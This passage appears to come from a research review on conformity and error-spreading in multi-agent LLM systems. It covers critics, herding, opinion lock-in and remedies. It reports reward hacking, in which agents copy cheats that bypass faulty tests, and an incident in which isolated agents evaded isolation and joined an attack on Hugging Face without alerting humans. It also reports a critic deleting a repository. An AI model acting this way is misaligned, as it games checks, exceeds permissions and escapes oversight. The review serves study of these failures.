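The critic was a cheaper model than most of those it checked. It added 13% to 25% to the cost on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on the software repairs. Requiring an agent to recheck its own work before finishing added 48% to 76% to the cost, for smaller or similar gains.

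Two cases show what the critic contributed. One agent wrote a pattern to find dates in a log file, tested it and declared the task complete. The critic then tried a line with the date before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. Another agent translated an old accounting program and passed all its own tests. The critic then tried a transaction that took a balance below zero and found that the new program wrote a minus sign but the original did not. Both agents repaired their work and passed the final grading, while the same models failed these tasks without a critic.

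In both cases the executor could reproduce the failure described in the objection, so it didn't have to decide whose judgment to trust. A reviewer that can run a date calculation could settle the contract case the same way, no matter how many agents had agreed on 3 April.

More checking helped, but with diminishing returns. On Terminal-Bench, average accuracy was 62.7% with one critic and one round of review, 65.8% with four critics and 66.1% with four rounds. The four critics were copies of one model and probably overlooked many of the same faults. The accuracy figures are averages over about 30 tasks on each benchmark, and they don't show that some individual models lost accuracy.

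A review can still fail in three ways when the critic can run tests. One agent confirmed that a faster version of a database query gave the right output, but overlooked the speed requirement. Another deleted a working repository to prepare for another test and couldn't fully restore it, which is a good reason to deny critics permission to change the work. In a third case, the critic correctly reported that a program left tasks unfinished after cancellation, but time ran out before the agent repaired it.

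Tests can also guard against false rejections. Jin and Chen propose testing a reviewer's suggested fix by running both the original program and the corrected one and comparing the results. If the original passes, the rejection was probably a mistake. This method is only as reliable as the tests, and a model has to write them when none exist. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), in which weaker models review the work of a GPT-5.4 agent, distinguishes evidence that a pipeline has only selected and organised from evidence backed by a check that the pipeline ran. It counts a change in the evidence as an improvement only if the reviewer catches more errors without rejecting more correct work, or rejects less correct work without catching fewer errors.

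*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that rejects any change that fails a mechanical check, even if the reviewing model approves it. Over roughly 50 rounds of changes, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that would have cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system's developers kept the reviewing model for questions that no mechanical check can answer, such as whether a new rule will apply to future cases or only fits an old one.

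## Large populations of agents and a real incident

In a large population, agents read what earlier agents chose, and later agents read their choices in turn. A small early error can therefore grow, or later agents can correct it. Researchers have tested which happens by running populations of agents through the same situation many times.

### Popularity counts in parallel worlds

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran an online experiment called Music Lab, in which visitors could download any of 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors entered an "independent world" with no download counts. Others entered one of eight "influence worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started from zero, so the researchers could compare how the same songs did in eight separate runs. When visitors could see the counts, the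 songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted this design for 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every model filled 17 worlds:

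- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts
- eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents, who saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order
- eight "strong influence" worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts and a list sorted by popularity

Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a world's recommendations moved away from those the same model made independently:

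divergence = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is a song's share of the recommendations in the influence world and *q* is its share in the independent world. If two songs are equally popular in the independent world, a 60–40 split in an influence world gives a divergence of 0.02 and a 90–10 split gives 0.37. The second split is four times as far from even as the first, but its divergence is 18 times as large.

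Unpredictability measures how much the influence worlds differ from one another. It is the difference between a song's shares in two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. If popularity counts pushed every world towards the same few songs, divergence would be high and unpredictability low.

Averaged over the models, divergence was about nine times the Music Lab figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because sorting the list raised people's divergence more than the models'. Unpredictability was close to zero when agents chose independently, and rose in every model when they saw counts. Early choices also had lasting effects. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did in 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and in all 13 under strong influence. Among people,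 this happened only under strong influence.

### Whether the populations corrected themselves

A song that leads early can still fall behind if later agents judge the songs for themselves. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared the song ranking in each half with the independent ranking. If the later ranking was closer to the independent one, the world had partly corrected itself.

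Human populations moved closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Their average correlation with it rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was about zero. Popular songs still tended to be the ones that agents liked independently, so the counts distorted the models' choices but didn't completely override them. Longer runs might have produced some correction.

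Reasoning models were less susceptible. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The reasoning models tended to have the higher scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability. Lower susceptibility also didn't guarantee that a population would correct itself.

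Hashemi and colleagues compare agents with people only qualitatively, because the two experiments differed in many ways. People listened to and downloaded songs, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could sample as many songs as they liked, but agents had to choose exactly four. Raising this number to 12 reduced both divergence and unpredictability, so the size of the effect depends partly on the design. People were also much more likely to pick songs near the top of a list, whatever the counts. The comparison among the 13 models is more reliable because they all did the same task.

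The choice of song has no right answer, so this experiment measures departure from independent judgment rather than error. The result still suggests caution about showing reviewers how many others have already approved something. The theory of information cascades describes this situation, and in this experiment the later agents didn't reliably undo the effect of early choices.

### Populations stuck against their own leaning

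A population can also stay committed to a position that most of its members would not choose independently. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent in a group of 50 read a list of the others' opinions and gave its own. The chance that it chose opinion A closely followed one formula, which resembles the one Okawa borrowed from the physics of magnets:

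P(A) = ½ (tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1)

As in Okawa's formula, *m* is the average opinion, which here runs from −1 (all B) to +1 (all A). β is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own leaning towards A.

Suppose β is 2 and an agent chooses A 60% of the time when the others are evenly split. If all the others support B, it chooses A only about 3% of the time, and more than 95% of the group continues to support B. If the agent chose A 88% of the time in an evenly split group, it would still choose A 12% of the time against unanimous opposition, which is enough for the group to drift back to A.

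The experiments showed both patterns. On one contested political question, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that began evenly split always settled on the same side. When 90% of the agents began on the other side, nearly every group stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups always settled on renewable energy, however they began. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where groups of Gemma agents could get stuck, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

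De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group misaligned because it has departed from its own leaning, not from the truth or from human values. The agents had little to go on except the list in their prompt, since they had no memory, didn't see their own earlier opinions and read no arguments. Agents with access to evidence might get stuck less often.

### Committed minorities

De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion. On the contested question, 35 of these agents turned a group of 50 to the other side, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. In some other cases, a stubborn minority of less than 10% was enough.

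Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied minorities in a simpler setting. In each round, two randomly chosen agents from a population of 24 each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but didn't know that it belonged to a larger population. With each of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, the whole population still settled on a single letter, as did larger populations of up to 200 agents.

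Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no detectable preference. Llama 3.1 70B chose M over Q 50.8% of the time in its first interaction, which was not significantly different from chance. By the third interaction, it chose M 56.3% of the time, because it didn't treat the two letters alike after a mixed history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing one agent before it has met any others would miss this bias. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can also override a model's existing preferences, and that the effect of group size differs between models.

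Once a population had agreed on one letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2%, or one agent among 48, to 67%. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. Converting a population took a larger share of committed agents when it had agreed on the letter it tended to favour. In Llama 3.1 70B, the population abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

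Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that a rule in the simulation made agreement more likely by favouring the last letter on which a pair had matched. They also questioned 14 models, most of which recognised the coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move. The models may therefore have reproduced what they had learned from published research. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in their *Reply* to that paper, answer that a population repeating its successful choices would have kept its established letter when a minority challenged it. This is a good argument against the idea that the models were following a memorised script, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that agents switched because they kept losing points when paired with the committed minority.

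These are the clearest results in which dissent wins. In live debates, an agent that alone has the right answer usually gives it up, but the committed agents never yielded because the experimenters had fixed their choices. They offered no reasons, and their influence came from persistence. A stubborn minority could therefore spread a mistake as easily as a correction, and a reviewer that stubborn would be impossible to correct.

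### Cheating after a teammate's success

Unlike the populations above, the agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) had a rule to break, so one choice was clearly wrong. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments (with designs and predictions fixed in advance) on 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade code written to get round the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could submit honest code that failed, report the faulty test or cheat. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, because the agent earns a passing grade without doing the work.

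In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The table shows how often agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in several experiments with somewhat different designs.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
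| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. The AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Rejection stopped the bad code from counting as a success but left it in the record, where other agents could read it.

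Vaid suggests two reasons. An "accepted" label may work as permission, and the code shows agents how to pass a test that honest work can't pass. The first reason doesn't require a teammate. Of 68 lone agents who read only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and no such sentence. As in Hu and Qu's experiment with answers that weren't attributed to a speaker, some of what looks like peer influence comes from the information alone.

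Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

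Objections reduced cheating most when they came before the cheat had won approval. In teams with unlabelled records and one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. A warning in the team chat reduced cheating, but an honest agent's note in the record above its own code made little difference. With the note, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it.

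Cheating also carried over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%).

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread from a single cheater.

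The experiments show that seeing a cheat caused more cheating, because Vaid changed what agents saw while keeping the task the same. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack,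 more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided not to take part at all. They also describe an agent that asked the group for consent to email an outside researcher and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it on ethical grounds. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the group carrying out the attack as the authority to report it to.

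The incident shows that, outside a designed experiment, hundreds of agents can join an activity that many of them have recognised as wrong, with hardly any objecting. It can't show that the group's example caused them to join, because no comparable set of agents faced the same opportunity without the message board. The agents also had a shared interest in the attack. Of 100 that joined during the busiest hour, 97 hoped to learn about the program that would score their work, according to an automated reading of their reasoning. The incident can't establish a general rate of objection either, because about 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI agents to search more than a thousand long transcripts, and they warn that the searches contained mistakes and may have missed important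 cases. The veto is also limited evidence because it concerned one proposal from an agent that had asked for objections before acting.

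## Tests of remedies

Most proposed remedies for conformity try to make agents harder to sway, which can also keep them from accepting valid corrections. Judging a remedy therefore requires measuring how much it lowers both the harmful and the beneficial revision rates.

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and then reads its peers' answers. With no remedy, it changes 20% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. The table compares a remedy that halves both rates with one that halves only the rate at which right answers become wrong.

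| | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 12 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 60 |
| Remedy that halves both rates | 6 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 60 |
| Remedy that halves only the harmful rate | 6 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 66 |

The two remedies would look equally good in a test that used only wrong peers, but the first leaves accuracy unchanged. A remedy raises accuracy only if

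*a* × fall in harmful rate > (1 − *a*) × fall in beneficial rate

where *a* is the share of answers that are right at first. With the same rates, halving both would add 7.5 right answers for an agent that starts with 90 and cost 5 for an agent that starts with 40.

### Instructions to stand firm

Hussain and Nielbo tested six remedies, four from earlier papers and two of their own, on their 23 open models, each facing four scripted peers. The table shows the change in both rates, in percentage points, compared with no remedy.

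| Remedy | Right answers kept, exams | Wrong answers corrected, exams | Right answers kept, hard science | Wrong answers corrected, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Focus only on the question | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| You are a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
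| Switch only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reason step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

Every instruction that required an immediate answer and made models significantly firmer also made them significantly less open to correction. The instruction to reconsider had the largest effect, but it reduced correction by almost two points for each point of firmness it added. If agents faced unanimous opposition equally often when they were right and when they were wrong, this instruction would help only an agent that is right more than about 66% of the time.

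Hussain and Nielbo plotted the first five remedies and the untreated models on a chart of the two rates, and the points fell close to a single downward line on each set of questions. They had written the fifth instruction to avoid this trade-off, but it produced the same one. They argue that the model has only its own answer and its peers' assertions to go on, and that an instruction can change how much weight each gets but gives the model no way to determine which is right. An intervention by Hao and colleagues also reduced harmful and beneficial adoption together, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

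Step-by-step reasoning was the only remedy that helped agents both keep right answers and correct wrong ones, and it did so only in subjects whose answers a person can work out. Hussain and Nielbo divided the 57 exam subjects into 20 of this kind, such as physics and formal logic, and 37 that mostly test recall, such as history and law. In the first group, reasoning raised the share of right answers kept from 70.7% to 77.9% and the share of wrong answers corrected from 62.9% to 72.5%. In the second, neither share changed significantly. Hussain and Nielbo grouped the subjects after seeing the results, but a rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 the same way.

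Reasoning helps here because it gives the model evidence that didn't come from its peers, but that evidence is useful only if the model can finish the reasoning correctly. On the hard science questions, where the models averaged 36.9% when working alone, reasoning, like any other instruction, made them firmer and less open to correction.

### Independent first answers

Other remedies change what agents see and when. The simplest is to have each agent record an answer before it reads anyone else's. That first answer can't be copied from another agent, and the group can return to it if the discussion goes wrong.

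*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested the second benefit on nine models. Four copies of a model judged 480 cases in areas such as hiring, content moderation and workplace safety, choosing whether to proceed, block or send the case for review. Each agent first decided alone, then decided again after reading vague comments, supposedly from its peers, that hinted at a plausible wrong choice. In a third condition, it also saw the other agents' private decisions. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models.

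| Model | Alone | After vague comments | After also seeing private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% |

The comments never stated a vote, yet with the three Gemini models they did at least as much harm as explicit recommendations from peers. When asked what their peers had privately decided, those models were also wrong between 67% and 77% of the time.

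Showing agents the recorded decisions restored nearly all the lost accuracy in most models, but Llama-3.1-8B lost slightly more. The agents that recovered only returned to the accuracy they had when working alone, so in these cases the exchange was no better than keeping the first answers. The comments always hinted at a wrong choice, so the experiment doesn't measure how many useful corrections agents would miss by trusting the private record over the discussion.

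### Secret ballots

A secret ballot can hide who cast each vote, and it can also hide the running count. The two protect against different influences.

Secret voting removes the pressure of an audience. That pressure made most models conform more when Bito and colleagues had them vote on which fruit to display in a room. GPT-5.1 barely changed its behavior when its vote was named, but it yielded much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. But secrecy doesn't stop agents from treating their peers' views as evidence. Five of the six models followed their peers more when the prompt said the peers had inspected the room. The vote had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy prevents errors.

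Hiding the running vote count keeps agents from copying the first votes. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), several then-leading models voted on one another's answers to hard science questions. When they could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% when they could not. Some agents cited the majority as their reason for choosing an answer. Disclosing the voters' identities led three of the agents to vote for their own answers more often, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. Open voting changed which answer won, but these figures don't measure whether the winner was right.

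*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a pilot in which agents in a simulated community sharing a limited resource cast 672 ballots on a proposal that came with a warning of severe harm. Agents could report ethical concerns in a private field, separate from the reason they gave publicly. The researchers varied the pressure on what agents said, from threats and rewards for silence to a promise of protected disclosure, but none of these clearly changed how often agents approved the proposal. With only four models, the pilot could easily have missed a moderate effect.

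### Hidden names and ranks

Debate prompts usually label which earlier answer is the agent's own and which came from a peer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these labels in *When Identity Skews Debate*. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, showing each agent one peer's answer.

With the labels, agents leaned towards the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and questions. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B took the peer's side in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own answer in 19.2%. Without the labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. This nearly even split doesn't prove good judgment, since an agent choosing at random would produce a similar one.

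On the medical questions, hiding the labels lowered Qwen2.5-32B's harmful revision rate by 64.3% of its earlier value and its beneficial revision rate by only 14.9%. When two copies of one model disagree and one is right, each is equally likely to be the right one, so there are as many opportunities for harmful revisions as for beneficial ones. Hiding the labels would then raise accuracy unless the harmful rate had started at less than about a quarter of the beneficial rate. In most of the other tests, the harmful rate also fell by a larger proportion than the beneficial rate.

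Choi and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Hu and Qu's finding that a wrong answer sways models almost as much when no speaker is given as when one is named. But Hu and Qu's models could still see which first answer was their own, whereas Choi and colleagues hid that as well. Replacing the peers' names with numbers would therefore be a weaker remedy than hiding which answer is the agent's own.

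Hiding names would also keep agents from gaining undeserved status. Bito and colleagues showed models a record of past meetings in which one speaker's proposals had always won. Four of the six models then followed that speaker more often, and three were more likely to follow someone else who wore a shirt of the same colour. But with names hidden, a reader can no longer give extra weight to an agent with a record of being right. A system could avoid this by showing each agent's past accuracy without its name or rank.

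### Fewer links, mixed models and shorter debates

If each agent reads only some of its peers, a mistake has fewer ways to spread through the group. In the model that Okawa borrowed from physics, reading fewer peers also makes a group less likely to lock in on one answer. But two peers may be enough to produce most of the conformity. When Bertalanič and Fortuna varied how many peers each of their ten agents read on the exam questions, agents adopted the most common answer 77.2% of the time with two peers and 85.5% with all nine. Accuracy never exceeded that of agents that reconsidered alone.

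Debates may still work better with limited communication. *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (2025) compared several fixed networks with one whose links changed at random every round. On several tasks, the random network was the most accurate and used the least communication. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) cites earlier work in which sparse debates matched or outperformed fully connected ones with less computation, and argues that choosing distinct peers at random is a strong alternative to elaborate routing. These comparisons don't show whether a sparse debate beats a vote on the agents' first answers, because they only compare forms of debate.

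Mixing model families is meant to keep agents from all missing the same errors. In the logic puzzles of Wu and colleagues, mixed teams were modestly more accurate and more stable than teams of one model if they included strong reasoners. No design choice did much for teams made up entirely of weak agents. Debate often hurt the mixed groups that Wynn and colleagues tested. Mixing may work better when agents' names are hidden, since models can discount a correct answer labeled as coming from another group. The evidence is somewhat stronger for outside reviewers, which judge work without joining the debate that produced it.

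Stopping a debate early gives errors less time to spread. Choi and colleagues report that the distortions caused by labelling answers accumulate over rounds. In their earlier comparison of debate and voting, five rounds of debate were less accurate on average than two. On the logic puzzles, however, a second full round of discussion did not significantly change accuracy.

Stopping a discussion as soon as all the agents agree saves money but doesn't protect a correct minority, because unanimity may mean that the minority has just given in. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds can leave some disagreement for a later check. Even the earliest stop comes too late if most of the harm occurs in the first exchange, as it seemed to on arithmetic in the tests by Choi and colleagues.

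### Telling agents to voice dissent

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model how a few agents with the right answer might win over a group that is nearly all wrong. Three quantities decide the outcome. The first, *c*, is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway. The second, *a*, is how often such an agent also adopts that answer in private. The third, *γ*, is how strongly agents that see dissent tend to move towards the right answer. In each round, the share of agents with the right private answer is multiplied by

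1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

The correct minority grows if this is above 1, which requires *c* to be below a critical value:

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the critical value is about 0.55. In the model, the minority initially grows by 27% a round when agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% a round when they withhold it 70% of the time. If agents never adopted what they said (*a* = 0), the minority would grow at any rate of withholding below 100%.

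Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on problems that agents can solve only by pooling the clues each one holds. Agents withheld dissent less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. The further withholding rose above a group's critical value, the less discussion improved on a majority vote. This also held on other benchmarks.

The effect of encouraging dissent depends on whether agents are withholding any. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents always to withhold dissent, the gain from discussion nearly vanished. When they forced agents never to withhold it, the gain rose only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models in this test, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. The researchers don't treat the private answers as proof of what a model believes.

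Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion, which seems to contradict Hussain and Nielbo. Models that reasoned were more likely to give the majority's answer in private as well, and they tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold contrary ones. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Reasoning helps an agent check its peers when the agent has all the information it needs to work out the answer. If a necessary clue is in another agent's prompt, more reasoning can't supply it and may make the agent more attached to a wrong conclusion.

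### When to overturn a majority vote

Another remedy is to change how the group counts votes, without changing the debate. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to decide when the dissenter in a 2–1 vote is probably right. Three models from different companies, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks separately and then debated for two rounds. They remained split on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these. The majority vote was right 74.3% of the time. Siding with the dissenter on only those 175 questions would have raised this to 84.3%.

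The program uses 22 signals from the record of each debate. Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the dissenter held its position throughout and whether it introduced new arguments. Four describe the pattern of votes. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which rates each side's reasoning and looks for errors without knowing the right answer. The program relied most on how many times agents had endorsed each side's reasoning and on the difference between the two totals. If the dissenter's reasoning had almost as much support as the majority's, the majority was less likely to be reliable.

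| Method | Right minorities restored (of 175) | Right majorities overturned (of 511) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Sentinel | 39 (22.3%) | 9 (1.8%) | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 (40.0%) | 94 (18.4%) | −1.37 points |
| Always side with the minority | 175 (100%) | 511 (100%) | −19.16 points |

GPT-4o restored more correct minorities than the program did, but it did more harm overall because there were about three times as many correct majorities for it to overturn. He et al. attribute GPT-4o's errors to blind spots it shares with the debaters. It may also have intervened too readily, whereas the program acted only when its estimate passed a threshold.

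The gain was 30 questions out of 1,754, and it varied widely by subject. On school mathematics, the program overturned 11 votes, all correctly, which raised accuracy by 8 points. On a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, it overturned only one vote. Seven of the nine mistakes came from science and technology exam questions. He and colleagues judged three of the nine questions ambiguous. In the other six, the dissenter was wrong but argued just as a correct dissenter would, with a steady position and seemingly independent arguments.

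The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions on which they scored the program, and some benchmarks had few split votes. With the best single threshold for all six, the gain was 1.08 points. The method also needs questions with known answers for training, and it can't help when the correct agent has already given in, because the vote is then unanimous.

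### Assigned dissent

A group can appoint a devil's advocate to oppose the other members. Hussain and Nielbo tested a version in which one of four scripted peers gave a different wrong answer from the other three. On the exam questions, this made 14 of the 23 models less firm, and the average gain was too small to distinguish from zero. But a dissenter who gave the right answer reduced conformity by 16 points on the short factual questions.

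Among people, a dissenter can reduce conformity even when the dissenter is wrong, as in Asch's experiment. Hussain and Nielbo cite a 1969 experiment by Allen and Levine in which an ally who agreed with the subject reduced conformity on every kind of question, while a dissenter who gave a more extreme wrong answer reduced it only on some.

Sincerity also matters when people dissent. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere minority with three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere minority stimulated more thinking in the group than any of them, and the researchers concluded that role-playing can't easily reproduce authentic dissent. A listener who knows that the objector is playing a part has less reason to wonder whether the objection is right.

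The social side of this explanation doesn't carry over easily to language models. An agent reading an objection can't see the courage or discomfort of the agent that wrote it, and if a sincere and an assigned objection used the same words, only a label could distinguish them. But a sincere objection is also evidence about whether the group is wrong. Suppose a group is wrong 20% of the time, and a sincere reviewer objects to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. An objection then raises the chance that the group is wrong from 20% to 60%. A reviewer told always to object does so whether the group is right or wrong, so only the content of its objection can change the chance from 20%.

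This gives assigned dissent a narrower use, making someone search for a flaw. It can also produce bad arguments, as it did when Chen and colleagues made agents defend opposing sides. In the *Minority Sentinel* experiment, GPT-4o mini was told to act as a rigorous auditor and resist conformity, and it was the dissenter in six of the nine cases where the program wrongly sided with the minority. An instruction to hold firm can thus make a mistaken agent persist, which makes it look credible as a dissenter.

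A direct test would show agents the same objection under three conditions: they are told that its author reached it independently, told that its author was instructed to object, or told nothing about the author. If agents respond the same way in all three conditions, they are ignoring information that should matter. If they dismiss the assigned objection even when it identifies a real error, the label has made assigning an agent to object useless.

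### Evidence that agents can check

Evidence can improve both rates because it helps an agent tell right peers from wrong ones. Hussain and Nielbo expect tools such as code execution and document search to do this more reliably than reasoning, since the model wouldn't have to work out the answer unaided. They haven't tested this. The closest evidence is that separate critics made coding agents more accurate when they could run programs. However, a test covers only what its author thought to include, and agents that share a misunderstanding may write tests that reflect it.

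A model can defer to a document as it does to a peer, and Hu and Qu's models did so when a retrieved reference was wrong. A citation therefore protects a group only if an agent opens the source, confirms that it contains the claim and considers whether it is reliable. The protocol by Chen and colleagues checked quotations automatically, which catches invented quotations but not errors in the source itself.

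A formal proof is the strictest kind of evidence because a program can check every step, regardless of who wrote it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, since a proof can be valid and still rest on a false assumption, such as a 30-day March.

Many questions have no such check. An agent without a reference work can't derive an obscure fact, and models abandoned right answers to such questions most often when the answer was a number (77.5% lost) or a date (74.4%). Forecasts can be checked only after the group has acted. Other questions depend on how to read a vague rule or weigh one person's interests against another's, and a source can supply the wording or the facts without settling the answer.

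On these questions, a designer can only choose how firmly agents should hold to their first answers. It makes sense for agents to hold firm if they are usually right, and to be open to changing their answers if their peers know more than they do. If the peers are copies of the same model with the same information, their agreement adds little evidence, so holding firm is less risky.

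## What the evidence implies for agent courts and legislatures

The rulings of an agent court and the laws of an agent legislature bind others, whereas a user can ignore a wrong answer from a group of agents. In some designs, these rulings and laws take effect as code before any person has read them. The evidence on conformity matters more for designs that rely more on agents to object.

### Who has to object in each proposal

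Ruan and Zhang designed AgentCity for agents with different owners to work together. Agents write the rules, software carries them out and humans judge disputes. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). A proposal needs at least five sponsors. A system agent then publishes performance data, and members take a straw poll before they debate in random order for up to three rounds. A presiding agent must keep minority positions on the ballot. Each member ranks all the options, and the vote counts if at least 60% of members take part.

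Members therefore have to object in the debate or on the ballot. If nobody does, software checks the winning proposal's budget, the skills it requires, the links between its tasks and its compliance with the separation of powers, but not whether it is a good idea. The law then takes effect. A panel of at least five humans can later freeze agents, order sanctions or amend the constitution. If the panel ignores a warning, software still freezes suspicious work, and agents that perform badly lose reputation. Neither the freeze nor the loss of reputation seems likely to stop a harmful law that agents carry out exactly as written.

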